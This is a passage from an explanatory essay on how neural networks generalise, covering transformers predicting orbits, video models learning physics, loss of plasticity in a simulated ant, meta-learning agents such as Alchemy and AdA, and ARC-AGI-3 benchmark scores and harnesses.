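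Newtonian mechanics explains why two positions can be enough. If Δt is the short time between readings, then

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

The network can copy every term from its input except the acceleration, which it has to compute. But transformers with longer contexts predicted better, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. A designer who selected networks only for accuracy would therefore have chosen those that fit an ellipse, as Kepler did, over those that compute the acceleration, as Newton did.

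These results show that a transformer can represent the force, but they do not overturn the earlier finding. Every planet in Liu's data orbited the same sun, so the force per unit of mass depended only on position, which made the problem easier. Vafa and colleagues also argue that a linear probe cannot establish which of the quantities it detects the network uses. Liu and colleagues speculate that networks that represent forces will cope better with situations unlike their training.

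The inductive bias probe may miss some of what a model has learned. Vafa and colleagues also applied it to transformers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, where the state is the position on the board. The trained transformer scored no better than an untrained one on either of the probe's two measures, and scored worse on one. Yet after further training on a new task, judging which colour had more pieces, the trained transformer was right 96 per cent of the time and the untrained one 75 per cent, so the earlier training had evidently taught it something useful about the board that the probe did not detect. Across different types of network, though, better probe scores went with better results on such tasks.

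The Othello networks were also more likely to treat two different boards alike if both allowed the same next moves. Predicting a legal move does not require telling such boards apart, so the networks' training task partly explains why they treated them alike.

### Balls at unfamiliar speeds

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, studied diffusion models that generate video by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. The models were small by current standards, and the team trained them from scratch so that earlier training on other videos could not affect the results.

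Each simulated video showed a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding without losing energy, or a ball launched sideways and falling along a curve. A network received the first three frames, which are enough to work out the speeds, and generated the rest. The researchers measured the average difference between the generated and true velocities.

For constant motion at speeds and sizes within the training range, the error fell from 0.022 for a small network trained on 30,000 videos to 0.012 for a large one trained on 3 million. The measuring method alone accounts for 0.010 of each error. At speeds and sizes outside the training range, the large network's error was 0.427, about 35 times higher. More data did not steadily reduce the error outside the range. A medium-sized network's error was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million.

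The networks did better with familiar objects in new combinations. In a more complex simulator, each scene contained a red ball and four of eight kinds of object, which makes 70 combinations. After the largest network was trained on six combinations, people judged 67 per cent of its videos of unseen combinations physically implausible. The figure fell to 18 per cent with 30 combinations and 10 per cent with 60. The training sets with more combinations were also larger, so this comparison does not separate the effects of variety and quantity. Network size mattered too, since the figure for a smaller network trained on 60 combinations was 24 per cent.

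Networks also filled gaps inside the training range well. When the team left some combinations of speeds out of the collision videos, errors stayed small if the training data surrounded the missing combinations but became large if it did not.

In another test, the team trained one network on videos of fast balls moving right, and a second on the same videos plus their mirror images. When shown a slow ball moving right, the first network tended to speed it up, and the second sometimes reversed its direction. Kang and colleagues say that both networks were imitating the closest training example. But a slow ball moving right is closer in velocity to a fast ball moving right than to one moving left, so the second network must have been using some other measure of closeness.

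### Colour before shape

To find out which resemblances mattered most, the team trained networks on videos in which two attributes always went together, then tested them with the attributes separated. For example, one network saw only red balls and blue squares. Every training video was consistent with both the rule that objects keep their shape and the rule that red objects end up as balls. These rules predict different outcomes for a red square. In all 1,400 test cases, the network turned red squares into balls and blue balls into squares.

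When colour competed with size, the network kept the colour and changed the size in all 202 cases. Further comparisons produced the order colour, size, velocity, shape, with each attribute overriding those after it.

This order gives an empirical answer to Goodman's question of which predicates a learner projects, but only for this kind of network. It does not explain why those predicates would be the right ones to project. Colour came first even though it has no effect on how anything moves in the simulator. The maze agent that preferred a yellow gem to a red line had also projected colour rather than shape.

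The order of attributes may depend on the values the researchers chose. Red and blue are easy to tell apart, but the difference between two similar shades of red might count for less than a large difference in size. Kang and colleagues also found that networks could recombine some attributes, including colour and size, to some degree, so the order is not absolute.

### Predictive features that people do not use

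Goodman's explanation was that people project the predicates they are used to projecting. The philosopher W. V. Quine added that natural selection had shaped the human sense of similarity, because noticing green things helped our ancestors survive and noticing grue things did not. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020) asks whether networks without this history might find other projectible features.

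Buckner's evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to mislead a network. In a well-known case, a change too slight for people to see led a network to label a picture of a panda a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence. Buckner describes experiments from 2019 in which Ilyas and colleagues trained networks only on altered images, and the networks then classified ordinary new images well. Removing the features that people cannot recognise made networks harder to mislead but less accurate on ordinary images. The features therefore carried real information about new cases, although many researchers had thought they were accidental noise in the training data.

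Buckner argues that such features might be projectible even though they look unnatural to people. Quine's reason for trusting human categories does not show that others would fail. But a useful feature may be an artefact. A lens flare in a photograph can help to predict where a bright light is, although it comes from the camera rather than the scene. Buckner therefore calls for a theory of the artefacts that deep learning produces.

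In a simulation, the experimenter can check some of these cases against the code. Colour predicted shape in Kang's training videos only because the researchers had paired them, and the prediction failed once they stopped. A planet's elliptical orbit is a genuine regularity, though it is not the law of force. Vafa's network may have relied on another regularity of this kind. The inductive bias probe could not have identified it, because researchers have to specify the world model they are testing for, as Vafa and colleagues acknowledge.

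### Narrow data, or a missing law

Kang's networks were trained only on simple simulated shapes, so their failures may reflect narrow data more than an inability to learn laws. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, tested six newer video models that already had broader training. They trained these models further on 5,206 simulated videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. The training rewarded only accurate reproduction of the videos and included no equations of motion. Before this further training, none of the models had produced a normal swing in any of 60 test cases.

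The lamps in training had effective lengths of 0.81 to 1.51 metres, and longer lamps swing more slowly. A model that copied the nearest example would make a 1.76-metre lamp swing as if it were 1.51 metres long. In every test, three of the six models produced swings that matched lengths outside the training range and on the correct side of it. A fourth did so in at least 33 of 36 tests.

Five models also reproduced a subtler effect. A pendulum takes slightly longer to complete a wide swing than a narrow one, with a period of approximately

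T ≈ Tₙ(1 + θ²/16)

where Tₙ is the period of a very small swing and θ is the greatest angle, in radians. The period at 60 degrees is about 7 per cent longer than at 10 degrees. This effect contributed less than 1 per cent of the swing's squared displacement in the training videos, yet the five models reproduced it after receiving two seconds of a true swing.

Only one of the models reproduced it from a single picture, in three of four runs. A model called Hunyuan left a lamp released at 60 degrees hanging motionless in the air, but showed it swinging correctly when given two seconds of earlier motion. Li and colleagues infer that a model may produce a wrong video because it misjudged the starting state, even when it has learned the law. This could also explain some of Kang's errors. If a network mistook a slow ball for a fast one and then kept it moving steadily, it would be following the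 law of inertia at the wrong speed, and the velocity error could not distinguish this from a failure to learn the law. A misjudged starting state less easily explains the balls that turned round.

Li and colleagues also trained two models from scratch on the lamp videos. Both had roughly half the error of the best pretrained model on videos like those in training, and both learned the effect of wide swings. But they matched lengths beyond the training range in only 14 to 18 of 36 tests, and merged three lamps into one. This supports the view that narrow data caused much of the earlier failure. However, the pretrained models may have been trained on videos of many swinging objects, so lengths missing from the lamp training videos were not necessarily new to them.

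How a model generates video also affects how well it generalises. Kang's networks processed all the frames of a video together. *ViDecide* (2026) tested video models on puzzles larger than any in their training, and models that worked this way solved almost none, while models that generated one frame after another solved between 32 and 51 per cent. The tests did not involve physics, but they show that models trained on the same range can perform very differently outside it.

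Other recent results fall between copying training examples and learning a general law. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) reports that models extrapolated only slightly beyond the object sizes they had trained on, but did better than copying the nearest training example at nearly every size outside that range. On *Apple-π* (2026), a benchmark for video models, models did better on motion under a single law than on cases where the result of one law becomes the starting point for another.

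The survey *World Models* (2026) concludes that video models capture regularities that correlate with physical behaviour but do not enforce physical laws. It leaves open whether a learner can find out how a world works by watching videos alone, or whether it also has to act. Li's lamps suggest that watching can teach a learner a lot when the motion reveals the relevant quantities. In the world of the lever and the gate, however, no amount of watching could have shown which one moved the other.

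## A simulated ant whose ground friction keeps changing

The planets and bouncing balls obeyed one law throughout, but experimenters can repeatedly change the ground under a simulated walking robot while it keeps learning. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, found that standard neural networks often recover less well from later changes than from the first. The networks gradually lose the ability to learn anything new, which the researchers call loss of plasticity.

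### The ant and its floor

The robot is a simulated ant, and the agent chooses the turning force at each of its eight joints. At every step, the agent gains a reward proportional to the distance the ant has just moved forwards, plus a fixed 1 point. It loses an amount proportional to the square of the size of its action, and a further amount if the ant makes hard contact with its surroundings. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps but ends early if the ant jumps too high, which often happens at the start of training.

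Every 2 million steps, once the current episode ends, the simulation draws a new coefficient of friction between 0.02 and 2.00. The draw is uniform on a logarithmic scale, so a value between 0.02 and 0.2 is as likely as one between 0.2 and 2. The agent gets no signal that the friction has changed. Its body and reward stay the same, but the fastest way of walking depends on the friction, so the agent has to relearn how to walk.

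The agent learns by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that alternates between collecting experience with the current policy and improving the policy a little. One network chooses the actions and another estimates future reward, each with two hidden layers of 256 units. These networks carry no memory from one step to the next, so they can adapt to a change in friction only by changing their weights, whereas the networks that predicted switching coins could adapt through their internal state while their weights stayed frozen.

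### Four ways of training the ant

Dohare and colleagues compared four versions of PPO, running each 100 times.

| Version | Adam settings | Penalty on large weights | Reward as friction keeps changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 0.9 and 0.999 | None | Good until the first change, then worse and worse |
| Tuned Adam | 0.99 and 0.99 | None | Much better than standard PPO, but much worse after the first two changes |
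| Tuned Adam with L2 regularisation | 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.001 | Largely maintained |
| Tuned Adam with L2 regularisation and continual backpropagation | 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.0001 | Little or no lasting decline |

In the successful versions, the reward fell whenever the friction changed and then climbed back, so the curve has a sawtooth shape.

Adam, the optimiser, updates each weight using its gradient, which gives the direction and steepness of improvement. It divides a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares, and its two settings determine how much of each old average it keeps. Suppose a weight's gradient has been 1 for a long time and then jumps to 100 for one step. With the standard settings, the first average rises to 10.9 and the second to about 11, so the weight moves by 10.9/√11, or about 3.3 times its usual amount. With both settings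 at 0.99, it moves by only a fifth of that usual amount. The standard settings therefore allow sudden large updates that can wreck a policy.

The researchers also ran the ant for 50 million steps on a floor whose friction never changed. Standard PPO improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it was failing in every episode. Experiments with this robot typically stop at about 3 million steps, which helps explain how researchers could overlook the problem. Changing friction therefore cannot be the only cause of the collapse on the changing floor. Even on a constant floor, an agent's data keep changing because its own behaviour does.

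### How a network loses the ability to learn

The learning algorithm stays the same over 20 million steps of training, and only the weights change. Dohare and colleagues therefore looked for useful properties of the small random initial weights that the later weights lack. They studied this most closely in a problem that needs less computation, recognising handwritten digits whose pixels they scrambled in a new way for each of 800 tasks. Three changes accompanied the loss of plasticity in that problem, and similar changes appeared in the ant when the friction was constant.

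First, units died. Each unit in these networks outputs a weighted sum of its inputs if the sum is positive, and zero otherwise. If the sum is negative for every input, the unit always outputs zero and its gradient is zero, so training no longer changes its incoming weights. After 800 tasks, up to a quarter of the units were dead with ordinary gradient descent, and about 60 per cent with Adam. In the ant experiment, most of the units became dormant.

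The weights also grew steadily. When weights are large, changing them in some directions can affect the error sharply, while changing them in others can barely affect it. A step small enough to be safe in the sensitive directions then makes hardly any progress in the rest.

Finally, the units came to duplicate each other. The researchers measured this by the effective rank of a layer:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ)

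where pₖ is the share of the layer's activity along its kth independent direction. Four directions with equal shares give an effective rank of 4. If one direction has 97 per cent and the other three have 1 per cent each, it is about 1.2, and most of the units offer nothing new to build on when the next task arrives.

These changes explain only part of the loss of plasticity. Dropout, a common technique that switches off random units during training, made the loss worse without noticeably worsening any of the three measures.

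### Resetting the units that do least

Continual backpropagation is ordinary gradient training with one addition, which is that it keeps replacing a few little-used units with fresh ones. It gives each unit a utility score u and updates it at every step:

new u = 0.99 × old u + 0.01 × |h| × Σ|w|

Here h is the unit's output and the sum runs over its outgoing weights. A unit scores low if it rarely responds or if the next layer barely uses its response. The algorithm picks the unit with the lowest score, draws new random incoming weights for it and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the new unit doesn't affect the network's behaviour until training changes those weights. The new unit also starts with a score of zero, so the algorithm protects it from replacement for a set number of updates, 10,000 in the ant experiment. The replacement rate there was 0.0001, so a layer of 256 units had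 at most about one unit replaced every 39 updates.

Without resets, L2 regularisation, which pulls all the weights towards zero, needed a penalty ten times as strong to prevent the decline, and the ant then stayed stuck with a mediocre policy. Resetting the whole network would restore its plasticity, but the ant would have to learn to walk from scratch. In a long series of image-classification tasks, the selective method kept some benefit from earlier learning. On the 5,000th task, it reached its best accuracy after ten passes through the data, compared with about 125 for a fresh network.

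### Three failures after a change

An agent may walk badly on a new floor simply because it still expects the old one. It pushes off as if it still had grip, and its reward drops until it learns the new friction. Even an ideal learner takes some time to adjust, as the hazard-rate calculations showed.

Catastrophic forgetting is a different failure, in which learning something new destroys what a network had learned before. The same weights store both, and training on the new data adjusts them without regard to the old. Suppose the friction goes from 0.1 to 1.0 and then back to 0.1. An agent that has forgotten how to walk at 0.1 must learn it again, although it may do so quickly. The ant experiment cannot measure forgetting well because it draws each friction from a continuous range, so the same friction almost never recurs. Continual backpropagation does not prevent forgetting and might add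 to it, because it measures a unit's utility only on current data. A unit that was essential at an earlier friction can therefore look useless now.

An agent that has lost plasticity cannot learn the new floor properly however long it stays there. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts a definition by Lyle and colleagues that makes this measurable:

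plasticity = (initial loss − loss after T training steps) / initial loss

The losses come from a separate probing task. A new network that reduces its loss from 2.0 to 0.5 in T steps has a plasticity of 0.75, while a heavily trained one that reduces it only to 1.8 has a plasticity of 0.1. The paper uses probing data close to the network's current outputs, which keeps the initial loss roughly constant throughout training, so errors in the network's old predictions don't distort the measure.

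People who write about induction usually ask what a learner should believe and when it should change its mind, and assume that it can. Bayes' rule is the same calculation after the ten-thousandth change in friction as after the first. But each time a trained network revises its predictions, it alters the weights it will need for the next revision. A network could be set up to respond promptly to failed predictions and still fail to learn the new law because its units have died.

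Anyone who relies on such a learner faces the same difficulty. The agent with the tuned optimiser coped fairly well with the first two changes in friction, but an observer who inferred that it would cope equally well with later ones would have been wrong. The later frictions came from the same distribution as the earlier ones, but the inference also assumed that the learner would stay the same.

### When an agent should never stop learning

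An agent should keep learning if every policy it could settle on would eventually perform poorly. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) makes this idea precise. It defines a basis as a set of fixed behaviours, such as all the policies a particular network can represent. A learning rule uses the agent's history to select a member of the basis. An agent stops learning if, after some possible history, it behaves like one member of the basis forever. A problem is one of continual reinforcement learning if none of the best available agents ever stops learning.

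Abel and colleagues give the example of a grid world with ten sets of rules. At each step, the world switches to another set with probability 0.001, and the agent is not told. Each set has a different best policy, so an agent that settles on one will have the wrong policy after the next switch. They compared two versions of a standard learning algorithm, one with a constant step size and one whose step size shrank to zero. The version with the constant step size kept learning and earned more reward.

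The answer depends on the basis. Suppose the lamp from the opening example changes colour at random every few hundred steps. If the basis contains only "always bet green" and "always bet blue", the best agent has to keep switching between them. If it also contains "repeat the last colour", the best agent can adopt that policy and never switch. Abel and colleagues accept this dependence and argue that practical limits on memory and computation usually suggest a natural basis. For the ant, the natural basis would be every setting of the weights in its policy network. If no single setting works best on every floor, the best agents never stop learning. If the basis instead contained networks with memory, a fixed network might identify the floor from recent steps and adjust the ant's walk.

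Under this definition, an ant whose behaviour keeps changing is a continual learner even if it never gets better at walking. *Position* (2026) uses the definition to argue that deployed agents should go on learning instead of keeping a fixed policy. But on the floor with constant friction, freezing standard PPO after 3 million steps would have produced a much better ant than letting it continue learning. Whether an agent should keep learning therefore depends on its learning algorithm as well as its environment.

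### Is exploration noise to blame?

In *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) repeat the changing-friction experiment with 100 runs and offer a different explanation. The ant's policy outputs a central value for each joint and adds random noise with standard deviation σ, so that the agent tries slightly different actions. Training also adjusts σ, which collapses towards zero under standard PPO. Under certain conditions, they prove that as σ shrinks, the gradients grow at least in proportion to 1/σ and the sharpest curvature of the training objective in proportion to 1/σ². Halving σ would quadruple that curvature, so a step size that was safe can become far too large.

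They tested this by controlling σ directly. When σ followed the path it had taken under L2 regularisation, standard PPO did about as well as the regularised version. They also let σ collapse but reduced the step size in proportion to σ². The ant's reward no longer collapsed, but it stayed slightly above 2,000, while other methods reached about 4,000. With the noise switched off, the final policy from continual backpropagation scored about 20 per cent lower than the one from L2 regularisation alone, so its advantage in the original experiment may have depended on the noise.

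Grieco and colleagues conclude that σ fully explains why the remedies work. Their results are strong evidence about L2 regularisation on this ant, but they did not match σ to the path it took under continual backpropagation. σ also cannot explain loss of plasticity in image classifiers, which have no such noise. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abbas, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reports the same problem in agents that cycled through Atari games. Those agents chose actions by estimating each action's value, so they had no σ to collapse. The ant may have had more than one fault. *AltNet* (2025) still describes the precise cause of plasticity loss as unknown.

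The noise can also matter in other tasks. Grieco and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to reach targets, then locked its base joint. When they reset σ to its initial value, the arm learned a new way of reaching within 100 rounds of training, much faster than versions without the reset. The advantage held on a real arm with 50 targets, although they tested only one trained policy per method.

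It is also unclear how much the suddenness of a change matters. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) reports that loss of plasticity is less of a problem when tasks change gradually, and suggests blending old tasks into new ones as a remedy. Dohare and colleagues had found a clear loss of plasticity in a problem they called slowly changing, but that problem changed by abruptly flipping one input bit at a time.

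### Large pretrained models

Developers usually freeze a language model's weights before releasing it, so a released model cannot lose plasticity through use. It could if they train it further. Dohare and colleagues expect little trouble from a single round of fine-tuning, because loss of plasticity builds up over many tasks. In one of their image experiments, earlier training helped a network until it had learned 40 classes, then hindered it.

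*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) looked for the effect in GPT-style models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, trained on text in several languages. As training went on, the models eventually became worse at learning a held-out Vietnamese task. The loss appeared later in larger models, but making a model ten times as large delayed it by less than a factor of ten. It also appeared when the mixture of languages never changed. The paper concludes that even large models will lose the ability to adapt efficiently if training goes on long enough. That is plausible, but the largest commercial models are far bigger than any the paper tested, and they might never be trained long enough for this to happen.

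*FIRE* (2026) tests ways of reinitialising language models between two phases of pretraining. The longer the first phase lasted, the less a model gained from keeping its old weights, which fits a growing loss of plasticity. Yet a complete reset never beat continuing with the old weights, because it erased everything the model had learned. The paper's method, a partial reinitialisation, handled the loss of plasticity better while keeping more of the earlier learning.

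## Agents trained across many worlds with different rules

The ant had to change its weights whenever the floor changed, and those changes gradually ruined its ability to learn. An agent that adapts through its memory can leave its weights alone, but its training has to prepare it for rules it has never encountered. One strategy is to train it on a large family of worlds with different rules and give it some time in each. No fixed routine earns much reward across the whole family, so training favours agents that work out the rules after they arrive. This is meta-learning, and as with the switching coins, it pushes a network towards Bayesian inference, with the family of training worlds as the prior. The task is harder here because the agent has to act to get its evidence.

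In 2021 and 2023, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published two attempts to train agents across many worlds with different rules. The researchers had generated every world themselves, so they could check in detail what the agents had and had not learned.

### A chemistry redrawn every episode

In *Alchemy*, Wang, King and colleagues (2021) trained agents on a video game about stones and potions. The player starts each one-minute trial with three stones, twelve potions and a cauldron. Dipping a stone into a potion may change the stone's size, colour or shape, and with it the stone's value, which can be −3, −1, 1 or 15 points. The player earns those points by dropping the stone into the cauldron. The rules for what each potion does, called the game's chemistry, stay the same for the ten trials of an episode, and then the game draws a new chemistry.

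There are 167,424 chemistries: 109 patterns of possible changes, times 48 ways of assigning effects to the potions' colours, times 32 ways of matching a stone's appearance to its hidden state. Some regularities hold in all of them. For example, red and green potions have opposite effects, and so do two other pairs of colours. A player who knows about the pairs starts with 48 possible ways to match six effects to six colours, and seeing one potion from each pair change a stone reduces these to 8, then 2, then 1. Without that knowledge there are 720 ways, and the same three observations leave 6. Meta-learning should supply this sort of knowledge, which applies to every chemistry.

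The standard of comparison is an ideal observer, a program that knows how the game generates chemistries. It tracks every chemistry that fits its observations and searches for the actions with the highest expected reward in the current trial. It averaged 284 points per episode, compared with 289 for a program with full knowledge of the chemistry, so a player who reasons well loses little by having to discover the rules. Another program, which dipped stones into random potions until they were worth 15 points, averaged 146.

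The two trained agents averaged 140 and 156. They had trained for about 4.4 million episodes, or roughly 27 for every possible chemistry, yet the better agent had closed only 8 per cent of the gap between random dipping and the ideal observer. An agent that received a plain list of the stones' and potions' features scored 155, so the three-dimensional scene did not explain the low scores. The agent's dipping revealed a good deal about the chemistry, but the agent didn't use that information. It used as many potions in the tenth trial as in the first, whereas the ideal observer used fewer. The agent's choices also fitted a model of a player who ignores the opposite pairs.

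Wang and colleagues then gave the agent aids to find out what it lacked. When they added the true chemistry to the list of features, the agent scored almost as well as the ideal observer. A list of the chemistries still consistent with the evidence helped nearly as much. The agent could therefore use the rules when it was given them but had failed to infer them. In the three-dimensional game, the same aids helped much less until the agent also received the plain list of features, which suggests that it had trouble connecting the information to what it saw.

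The most interesting aid was an extra training task in which the network had to report how many stones and potions of each appearance were present. When the input was a plain list of features, this task brought the agent's performance close to the ideal observer's without any extra information at test time. The counts do not reveal the chemistry, so the network must have been capable of inferring it all along, but training on reward alone had not led it to do so.

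### AdA and its hidden rules

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) took up Alchemy's idea on a much larger scale. They trained an agent called AdA (Adaptive Agent) in XLand, a three-dimensional world that the agent sees in first person. Their version of XLand has production rules, each with a condition and a list of new objects. For example, when a yellow sphere and a black cube come near each other, both might vanish and leave a purple cube. The goal is also a condition, such as holding a black cube, and the agent earns reward for as long as it is met.

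A program generates each task by drawing a goal and adding a chain of one to four rules that the agent must trigger to produce the objects the goal requires. It places the starting objects in the world with up to ten distractors, and adds dead-end rules that can use up a necessary object and leave only distractors. Finally, it hides some of the rules. It may conceal a whole rule, one object wherever it appears in the rules, or the relation that triggers a rule. More than 10⁴⁰ tasks are possible, and the researchers drew a pool of 25 billion for training.

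A trial lasts 10 to 40 seconds. The world then resets, but the agent keeps its memory. A training episode has one to six trials of the same task. In a test task called Wrong Pair Disappears, AdA must hold a black cube, but none exists at the start. One hidden rule creates the cube when the right two objects meet, and another destroys the ingredients. AdA's weights stay frozen throughout the task. In its first trials it tries different combinations and finds either the solution or the dead end. Once it finds the solution, it goes straight to the right objects in later trials and gets faster at combining them.

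AdA's memory is a transformer that covers about 1,800 steps, enough for six of the longest trials. A recurrent network of similar size adapted far less well, but letting that network look back at stored moments made up most of the difference.

The choice of training tasks mattered as much, because most random tasks were too easy or too hard for AdA to learn from. The most effective method kept an archive of tasks on which AdA's estimated regret was high in the last trial, after it had had time to explore. The archive therefore held tasks on which AdA could still improve, and new tasks replaced those it had mastered. Agents trained on tasks drawn uniformly at random did much worse. Adversaries that look for high regret had similarly exposed the wrong goals of cheese-seeking agents.

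### Repeated trials, people and size

The researchers tested AdA on 1,000 new tasks from the same generator and measured its reward in the last trial. AdA scored higher with more trials on more than 80 per cent of the tasks. The largest gain came from having a second trial.

The team also recruited 100 people to play 30 tasks it had written by hand. After 23 practice tasks, each person attempted each of the 30 with a set number of trials, from one to eight. Both the people and AdA improved with more trials, AdA at least as steeply. Their absolute scores are harder to compare because the people reported lag while playing. "Human timescale" describes only the time spent on the new task. AdA had already trained for 100 billion steps, which is at least a century of play at the game's 30 frames per second, while the people had the 23 practice tasks and whatever they already knew.

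Among transformers of 6 million to 265 million parameters, larger networks did better, especially when they had more trials and on the tasks where AdA was weakest. However, a network with 265 million parameters did worse than one with 23 million when both were trained from scratch. It overtook the smaller network only when it began by imitating an agent that had already been trained.

More varied training tasks also helped. Agents trained on the pool of 25 billion tasks beat agents of the same size trained on 200 million, and the gap was wider for the larger network. Bauer and colleagues suggest that large networks are especially likely to overfit a smaller pool. Their comparison does not show which kind of variety mattered, because the larger pool had both more layouts (50,000 instead of 4,000) and more combinations of goals and rules (500,000 instead of 50,000).

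Training AdA took about five weeks on 64 specialised processors, so few others could repeat the experiment. *XLand-MiniGrid* (2023) offers a small grid-world version for researchers without those resources.

### More experience, more tasks or new rules

Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, distinguish three ways of enlarging an agent's training that people often lump together. In Alchemy, for example, a designer could let the agent play longer under one chemistry, which gives more data from the same world. The designer could also set new aims or starting positions, which gives more tasks under the same rules. The third way is to change the chemistry, and only this forces the agent to find out how the world works. In this sense, moving CoinRun's coin changed the task, while varying AdA's production rules changed how the world worked.

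Zhang and colleagues argue that agents which must cope with new rules need training of this last sort, and they express its aim as

maximise the average, over worlds E drawn from p(E), of the return in E

where p(E) is the distribution of rule-sets that the designer generates. Training on more tasks in a single world maximises the return in that world only. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but theirs is a position paper and does not test how much each sort of variety contributes. They also require that a new rule-set make a difference the agent could observe. Rewriting a game's code adds nothing to p(E) if every way of acting would lead to the same observations as before.

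Whether an agent faces a new task or new rules depends on how one describes the world. Alchemy's chemistry could count as a hidden part of the starting state, like a face-down card. Alchemy would then be a single world with fixed laws, and each episode would start it differently. The lamp that turns blue after 1,000 steps can also be described either way. The agent's problem is the same under both descriptions, but treating Alchemy as a single world makes it clear that something stays constant.

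### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, released a test of this ability in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes it as a collection of turn-based games on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what the actions do and what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels. The first serves as a tutorial, and later ones combine mechanics from earlier ones. According to *Schema* (2026), there are 25 public games, 55 semi-private games for official evaluations and 55 private games for a competition.

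The score rewards a player for learning with few actions. *VISTA* (2026) gives the formula for a completed level as

level score = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

where a is the number of actions the agent took and h is the human standard. To set h, the foundation takes people who were playing the game for the first time and completed the level, and uses the median of their action counts (the higher of the two middle values if there are two). If h is 40, an agent that takes 40 actions scores 1 and an agent that takes 80 scores 0.25. An unfinished level scores 0. Thinking is free, but restarting a level costs an action, as *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) notes. Level 2 carries twice the weight of level 1, level 3 three times, and so on, so an agent that completes the first three of six levels at the human pace earns only 6/21 of the marks, or about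 29 per cent.

People can solve all the games in ARC-AGI-3, but the best frontier AI system scored only 0.50 per cent in March 2026. In July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* reported 30.16 per cent for Anthropic's model of that name. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7 per cent for that model with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness.

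A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and determines what the model retains from one step to the next. On the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. At the same reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness and 98.6 per cent on the Provider Adapter, so the extra 36 points came from the harness. Comparing 99.9 per cent with an older model's Standard score would count the harness's gain as part of the newer model's improvement. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. When it could retain its reasoning, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard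 had got past the first.

The Standard score is therefore the better measure of progress since the spring, though the higher score may better show what Astra can do with a good memory. ARC Prize also reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. That figure must be for the Provider Adapter, because an agent that used so few actions on the Standard harness would have scored far more than 62.7 per cent.

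People's early lead may have come partly from seeing rather than reasoning. When *DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt five of the public games as text, people no longer took fewer steps than the AI. However, the text versions could not reproduce the originals exactly, because some of the puzzles are inherently spatial.

### A family that somebody chose

The main objection to training on many worlds is that a new world still comes from a family the designer chose. AdA had not trained on its 1,000 test tasks, but the same program generated both those and its training tasks. The future therefore resembled the past in that both came from the same family, as Valiant's theorem requires. If 1,000 tasks are drawn at random from that family, the share on which AdA improves has a 95 per cent probability of lying within about 4 percentage points of the share for the whole family, but it implies nothing about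 worlds outside the family.

AdA's generator also left out rules that change over time. Its conditions depend on whether objects touch, are near each other, are held or are in view. None depends on time, and a rule that holds in the first trial of an episode holds in the last, so the generator could not produce the lamp that turns blue without warning or a rule that lapses after the third trial. The prior learned from this training would give such changes no weight, and AdA was never rewarded for checking whether an old discovery was still true.

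A few tests did go beyond AdA's training. It had trained with at most six trials per task, but it kept improving up to 13 trials and no further. Training with up to 24 trials and a longer memory extended the improvement to episodes of more than half an hour. In another test, an expert agent controlled AdA's body during the first trial, which had never happened in training. AdA still benefited from the demonstration, though it did not match the expert.

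AdA did less well with an unfamiliar kind of problem. One of the hand-written tasks requires the player to use one object as a tool to move another, which is extremely rare in XLand. People could solve this task, but AdA could not. The team also showed AdA human demonstrations of some tasks, which worked remarkably well in some cases but could not make up for gaps in the range of training tasks. Even the hand-written tasks used XLand's own objects and rules, so the comparison with people did not test AdA far outside its training.

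The games of ARC-AGI-3 are a harder test, because their designers do not train the models and tried to make each game unlike existing ones. As a rule of thumb, they considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. This rule measures novelty by length of description, which earlier served to compare laws. Yet these games also form a family, because they all rely on a short list of basic ideas, such as persistent objects, simple geometry and intuitive physics. In the later levels, players do better if they assume that what they learned earlier still holds. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports ARC Prize's own caution that closed, deterministic puzzles do not capture the open-ended complexity of the real world.

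Developers can also train a model on the same family of tasks that a test uses. ARC Prize believes that this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier tests, which used static puzzles. A model can invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on its own successful reasoning, millions of times over. As evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* cites a Gemini 3 model that used the earlier tests' numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the prompt never mentioned it. Such training could have contributed to the rise in scores during 2026, but the scores alone cannot show whether it did. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that agents may overfit the quirks of synthetic worlds, but argue that controlled rule changes are still useful for developing ways to adapt, because uncontrolled experience rarely provides such changes.

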